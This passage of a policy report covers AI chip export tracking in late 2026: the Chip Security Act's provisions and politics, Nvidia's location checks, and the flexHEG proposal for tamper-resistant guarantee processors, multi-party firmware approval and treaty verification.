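The signed challenge that O'Gara and colleagues propose would expose such a stand-in, because the computer in Singapore doesn't have any chip's private key and forwarding the challenge to Shenzhen would take too long. But the measured response time would also include the time the chip takes to sign. If that signing time varied by 20 milliseconds, the maximum distance would grow by up to 2,000 kilometres. It is unclear whether Nvidia's location check uses such a signature. Nvidia describes signatures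 for the firmware measurements, but not for the ordinary readings.

The Chip Security Act has the same weakness. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that the draft does not specify what should happen if users falsify the readings or break the protected part of the chip that a check relies on.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is close to passing but was not yet law on 5 December. In July, legislators added it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

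Its prospects improved in November. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) quotes lawmakers and advocates who thought the measures were more likely to pass after reports that Jensen Huang had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Negotiators expected to release the defence bill within days.

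Under the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site would count, and so would a signal that a chip sends when it comes online. A company could also attest to where its own chips are, according to Newsroom America. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms are acceptable.

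Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the committee's text with the original. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the main clauses:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a basic mechanism | Within 180 days of the law's passage | Within one year |
| Companies must report tampering or a failure to confirm a chip's location | Rule due within 180 days | Rule due within one year |
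| Commerce must finish assessing stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce can then require those mechanisms | It must | It may, within a further two years |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore not become compulsory until four years after the law passed. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or come at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Commerce is allowed, but not required, to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

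The clauses that Rehman quotes do not require vendors to publish a mechanism's source code or let outsiders examine it. The audits they describe cover the buyer's premises, not the vendor's code. CSIS notes a safeguard requiring Commerce to ensure that a mechanism creates no exploitable weakness. That would give American officials a reason to inspect the code, but a foreign buyer would still have nothing to check. A clause requiring vendors to publish the source code of any compulsory software, along with reproducible builds, would fill part of this gap without writing a specific technology into law.

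One of the companion measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Most owners of monitored chips would then be in other countries, such as Malaysia and Singapore, so it would be more important for the published code to reassure those owners and their governments than to reassure Beijing.

### Is the tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March as new and untested. It also warned that rushing complex security features into law risked "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The article also mentions a letter from companies that support the bill, including GeoComply, which sells location checks to online services.

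Representative Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's position in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. He said the company's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put anything in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request to confirm this. Foster cosponsors the bill, so his account is not neutral. But the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop", and says prototypes already run on H100s.

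Eighteen days after the interview, Nvidia announced that it would use Fleet Intelligence against smuggling. The announcement supports Foster's claim that Nvidia can build a location check, but it does not show that the check would defeat a determined owner. The association can still argue that nobody has tested the technology at scale against capable smugglers. The CAIS Action Fund replies that chip makers cannot demand worldwide testing first while opposing the deployment that would provide it.

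### Optional software and smugglers

Nvidia's distinction between optional software and hardware controls is partly sound. An owner can read the agent's code, watch its traffic and delete it if it does something unwanted, but can do none of this with a circuit, where a flaw lasts as long as the chip. But the distinction combines two questions, whether a mechanism is in software and whether its use is voluntary. The Chip Security Act would allow compulsory software or inspections with no change to the chip, so Nvidia's case against hardwired kill switches does not apply to the bill's mildest options. Nvidia itself now makes software compulsory for neoclouds.

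Supporters of a mandate reply that a smuggler will not install an optional program that reveals where the chips are. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites prosecutions announced in December 2025 and March 2026 to dispute Jensen Huang's claim that there was no evidence of diversion. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, Faisal reports. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has few resources to follow chips through many companies and countries.

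Software that smugglers avoid can still help detect smuggling if honest owners have to use it, because missing chips are then easier to notice. Suppose a neocloud bought 10,000 chips and 9,400 report from its data centre. The other 600 may be broken, in storage or smuggled to China, and an inspector can ask to see them. If the chips are Blackwells, attestation also makes it hard for the company to fake the 600 missing reports, since each would need a genuine chip's private key. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a company that cannot account for the missing ones.

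This works only for buyers who want to stay in business. A shell company can buy chips, report for a month and disappear. Nvidia's agent is read-only, so it cannot disable those chips, but honest owners also have less to fear from it.

Foster wants to close this gap. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a stricter bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect. A check built into the chip would affect even a smuggler who never installed Nvidia's software. It would also give the licence issuer a power much like the remote shutdown that the Chinese regulator alleged in 2025.

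## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a design meant for rivals

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most detailed public proposal for governance hardware that rival states could both accept and no single government would control. The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out a first version. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where two of its four authors worked, then commissioned a three-part report, which appeared in April 2025.

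States that might sign an agreement on AI have no inspector they all trust, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a device instead. It would check a claim inside the owner's data centre, such as that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, and report only the result. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* adds the commercial argument that countries could export AI chips more widely if they could verify how buyers used them.

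### A small open processor beside a closed chip

A flexHEG has two parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip, checks whether the chip's work meets an agreed rule and signs a statement of the result. Depending on its firmware, it may also block work that breaks the rule. The secure enclosure surrounds both chips and protects them from tampering.

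Nvidia could hardly publish the design of a whole AI chip without helping its competitors. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a separate guarantee processor can be smaller, simpler and slower, and contains none of the chip maker's trade secrets. Its designers could start from OpenTitan or Caliptra and use the result beside AI chips from several makers. But a separate part is easier to leave out. The interim report warns that someone could intercept AI chips before the factory adds the guarantee processor, unless each AI chip works only with its own guarantee processor.

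Petrie and Aarne favour placing the guarantee processor on the only route by which data and instructions enter the AI chip, a position they call an interlock. They see the network card as a practical place for it, since the card carries traffic between servers and a data centre can replace it. However, the 72 AI chips in one of Nvidia's large racks also exchange data over links that bypass the card, so the card would also have to read the chips' memory. A skilled attacker might be able to falsify those readings.

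A limit on the total computation behind a model shows how the device could check a rule without revealing the work, even when thousands of chips share it:

1. Each guarantee processor starts a log with a new identifier for its chip and a count of zero. It adds to the count as the chip works.
2. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor sends its log too.
3. The receiving guarantee processor copies any entries it lacks. If both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
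4. At the end, the sum of the entries is the computation that could have contributed to the result. A guarantee processor can sign a statement that the sum is below the limit and keep the log private.

Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If chip A kept only a running total, it would add chip B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, but the log gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

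An owner could try to cheat by presenting the output of an earlier run as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying any outside data that an auditor has not vouched for. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and nine delays, or more than two years.

The guarantee processor still needs a reliable count of its own chip's operations. If that count comes from Nvidia's closed circuits, the guarantee depends on trusting Nvidia, even though the processor is open. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor repeat a random sample of the calculations, and want it to be fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 computing blocks on a Blackwell chip. That means several trillion operations per second, far more than a security chip like OpenTitan can do. A guarantee processor also becomes larger and harder to audit as it checks more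 for itself.

### Three ways to rule out backdoors

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a flexHEG, including three about backdoors. The device must have no hidden functions for surveillance or control, which would harm the owner. It must have no deliberate security flaws that let insiders escape the rules, which would harm everyone relying on its reports. Third parties must also be able to verify that it works as expected. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who conceived the idea, makes the owner's trust part of the definition.

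One way to meet these requirements is to publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The Bochum experiments suggest that inspectors could do this for a small chip made in an older process, if they also had layout information. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices. This would give a 63% chance of testing at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1% chance if there were ten. To stop a saboteur from steering those ten to a particular customer, the paper proposes giving each customer a random mix of devices.

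Designers could also use a field-programmable gate array, a reconfigurable chip that Huang and his colleagues recommend. Outsiders can audit the published configuration, and the chip's regular structure should make physical changes easier to spot. A processor as slow as Huang's could sign reports, but repeating trillions of calculations would require a much larger array with many circuits working in parallel.

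The option that best suits rivals is to have several makers each produce a guarantee processor to the same specification. All the processors run the same instructions, and the device compares their answers before acting. Petrie and Aarne suggest three processors and a majority vote, which means that two must agree. Aarne and Petrie also describe a device with two processors, one from each rival bloc, which locks if their outputs differ. What a dishonest maker can do depends on the rule:

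| Rule | Makers needed to pass a false result | Makers needed to stop the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Three processors, two must agree | Two | Two |
| Three processors, all must agree | Three | One |
| Two processors, both must agree | Two | One |

Under the majority rule, the chip keeps working if one processor is broken or malicious. But if two of the makers are in allied countries, their processors can always outvote the third. A unanimous rule lets one honest maker prevent a false result, but it also lets any maker halt the chip by building in a hidden trigger that makes its processor give wrong answers. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that extra processors may increase this risk of sabotage.

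If two hostile blocs could not agree on a neutral third maker, they would need the unanimous rule. Each would then have to accept that the other might be able to stop its chips, though the threat would be mutual if both used the same device. Countries outside the blocs could also rely on the device if they believed the blocs would not collude.

Comparing answers does not catch a mistake in the shared specification, because every processor will repeat it. Encryption normally uses random numbers, so even uncompromised processors would give different answers unless they used the same numbers. A saboteur who controlled the circuit that compares the answers could also ignore the processors. Aarne and Petrie leave the electronics to later work, but suggest protecting this circuit with several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc.

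### The secrecy of the enclosure

The simplest enclosures, such as seals watched by cameras, only leave evidence of tampering for inspectors to find. If the device must also constrain a state that openly breaks an agreement, the enclosure has to disable the AI chip before an attacker can reach the guarantee processor. Sensors could detect a cut in a fine mesh of conductors or a change in how radio waves travel inside the box. Capacitors would then apply a damaging voltage to the chip, and a battery would power the sensors when the main supply was off. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

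The enclosure is the part of a flexHEG that most needs to withstand the owner, but its makers are the least willing to publish their methods. The best enclosures on the market protect small encryption devices, which produce far less heat than an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the top rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard, all from IBM or a company called Private Machines. They found little public information about how any of these products resist tampering. They think this is probably because secrecy is common in hardware security, where attackers have more of an advantage than in cryptography.

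The designers have also become less confident in these products. In 2024 they wrote that it was unclear whether a state could break into the best enclosures. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne wrote that states "can likely compromise" them, at an unknown cost per device. They argue that an enclosure need not be perfect if breaking the rules costs more than it is worth. That is a reasonable standard for a limit on large training runs, because a cheat would have to open thousands of enclosures without inspectors noticing. It is less reassuring for a company protecting its model from theft, since a thief might need to open only one.

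Aarne and Petrie want to publish the procedures for overseeing production. They reason that the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the procedures anyway, so publication would mainly help independent reviewers. The same argument applies to an enclosure that rivals design together.

It applies less well to another arrangement they consider, in which each bloc builds the enclosures for the other's chips. Secrecy could help there, because the owner would not know the defences, but the owner would have to run his most valuable chips inside a rival's sealed box. Aarne and Petrie think that denying the designers access to the chips would address many of the worries about backdoors. But a hidden timer, which Petrie and Aarne list among the possible means of sabotage, would need no access.

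Sealed enclosures also make repairs harder. When Meta was training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips in each enclosure so it can keep working after a few fail.

### Changing the rules by agreement

A flexHEG accepts new firmware only if enough of the parties named in advance have signed it, as in the threshold schemes for signing keys. Petrie and Aarne would let minor changes pass with fewer signatures, such as adjusting a number within a fixed range. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a few major states or groups of states must all sign. The factory loads their public keys when it assembles the device.

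Each firmware version has a limited lifetime, such as three months, after which the device locks unless the owner has installed a newer one. This forces owners to update, but it would also let one state shut down every device by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie therefore allow a smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, to extend the current version's lifetime. If three approvers disagree about a new limit on training, any one can veto it, but the other two can keep the devices running under the old rules.

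Choosing how many signatures an extension should require is difficult. If one is enough, a state could join the others in approving a stricter version and then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. If two out of three are needed, two allies can refuse to extend until the third gives in. Their own chips would stop too, but a state that had found a way around the lock would lose little.

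Attestation can show which version a chip is running, but a state might claim to have lost the chips it did not want to show. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that refuses to sign conflicting versions, but leave the details to further research.

Letting a large majority approve new rules would make urgent changes easier. But Petrie and Aarne's design allows an update to change the list of approvers. If updates required six of nine signatures, six states could sign one that removed the other three, so major states would probably demand a veto.

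A permanent set of basic rules could make a standoff less dangerous. A device whose firmware had expired would fall back on these rules, which might allow any work on a small group of chips. But if someone found a flaw in these rules, nobody could fix it on a device whose owner refused to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be too difficult for early versions.

### Prototypes and timetable

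In 2024 the authors reported that work was under way on a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts, with open hardware and software. Each unit was to cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor, and was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use in detail. These measurements are hard to fake without altering the hardware and can help identify the type of work a chip is doing, but they don't record individual calculations or the data passing between chips.

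Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres planned for the second half of the decade. By their own estimate, hardware built into new AI chips would miss that date. They allow one to four years for makers to add it to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. If makers had started work in April 2025, this total of 3.7 to 7.9 years would have meant that the new chips displaced the old ones between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Slower growth in the number of AI chips would lengthen the wait, because old chips would stay useful for longer. Until then, states would have to register and inspect chips without a guarantee processor.

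The authors therefore recommend starting with parts that fit existing machines. If these proved easy to integrate, Petrie and Aarne thought that deployment could take two to four years. They outline a programme for an outside team, costing $10 million to $100 million:

| Project | Estimated work in person-years |
|---|---|
| An enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 2 to 10 |
| A study of existing network cards and an open guarantee processor | 12 to 44 |
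| A verified log of calculations across many chips | About 24 |
| Software that checks the log against a rule | At least 14 |

The four projects would take about 50 to 90 person-years in total, or more if the last one grows, and the team would then have to combine the results. This is a small programme by chip industry standards, but a data centre could not install the finished parts without help from the companies that make or run its equipment. The roadmap does not name a funder.

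Other projects made progress on some of the same parts in 2026. For example, OpenTitan had a commercial release and Apple used two independent roots of trust. But on-chip metering still needed research. By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, even a retrofit started in April 2025 would have been ready between April 2027 and April 2029.

### Objections and replies

Petrie and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a worldwide system for controlling computation. But they argue that several states would have to approve each rule, and that a device that only reports gives governments no new power to coerce anyone. They also doubt that major states would build such a system unless they thought AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case those states would impose some kind of oversight anyway.

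The second reply holds only until an update lets the device block work as well as report on it. Petrie and colleagues think that devices limited to reporting, with no forced updates, would best protect privacy. But an owner who can refuse updates could keep a flaw that helps him cheat, and other states would then have to stop accepting his reports.

Dalrymple's original idea was more ambitious. The device would have enforced agreed rules without telling any authority where it was or who owned it, and would have rejected any update that weakened these protections. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now consider this infeasible, at least for early versions, for several reasons:

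- A chip cannot tell whether someone looking for flaws in a computer system wants to repair them or exploit them.
- Nobody could justify complete trust in a new enclosure, so inspectors would have to visit, and they would need a register of owners and locations.
- It is hard to define a "backdoor" precisely enough for firmware to recognise and reject an update that contains one.

In his February 2025 talk, Dalrymple cited a US military research project as evidence that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs. He divided the flexHEG problem into six smaller ones and said they were "still not all completely solved".

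Critics of AI treaties also argue that a state which expects to win a race in AI will break any agreement. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side and winning the race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let d be the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and p the probability that the first side to cheat wins if it does not. Cheating does not pay if

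W × (1 − d) × p < 1

They take W = 1.5 and d = 0.1 as reasonable values. Cheating is then worthwhile only if p, the chance of winning, is above about 0.74. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, that threshold falls to 0.56. Nobody can measure these values, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is sensitive to W. The model is more useful for showing why fast detection matters, since a cheat who goes undetected for longer builds a bigger lead and has a higher p.

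Devices that enforce rules could make this problem worse. A state that secretly finds a flaw in the shared firmware can free its own chips while its rival's stay locked, then veto any update that would release them. If the devices only report, a state that catches its rival cheating can abandon the limits immediately. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, if the reports are enough to control the risks. Publishing the firmware would give the rival the same chance to find the flaw, but the rival would still need the cheating state's signature to install an official fix.
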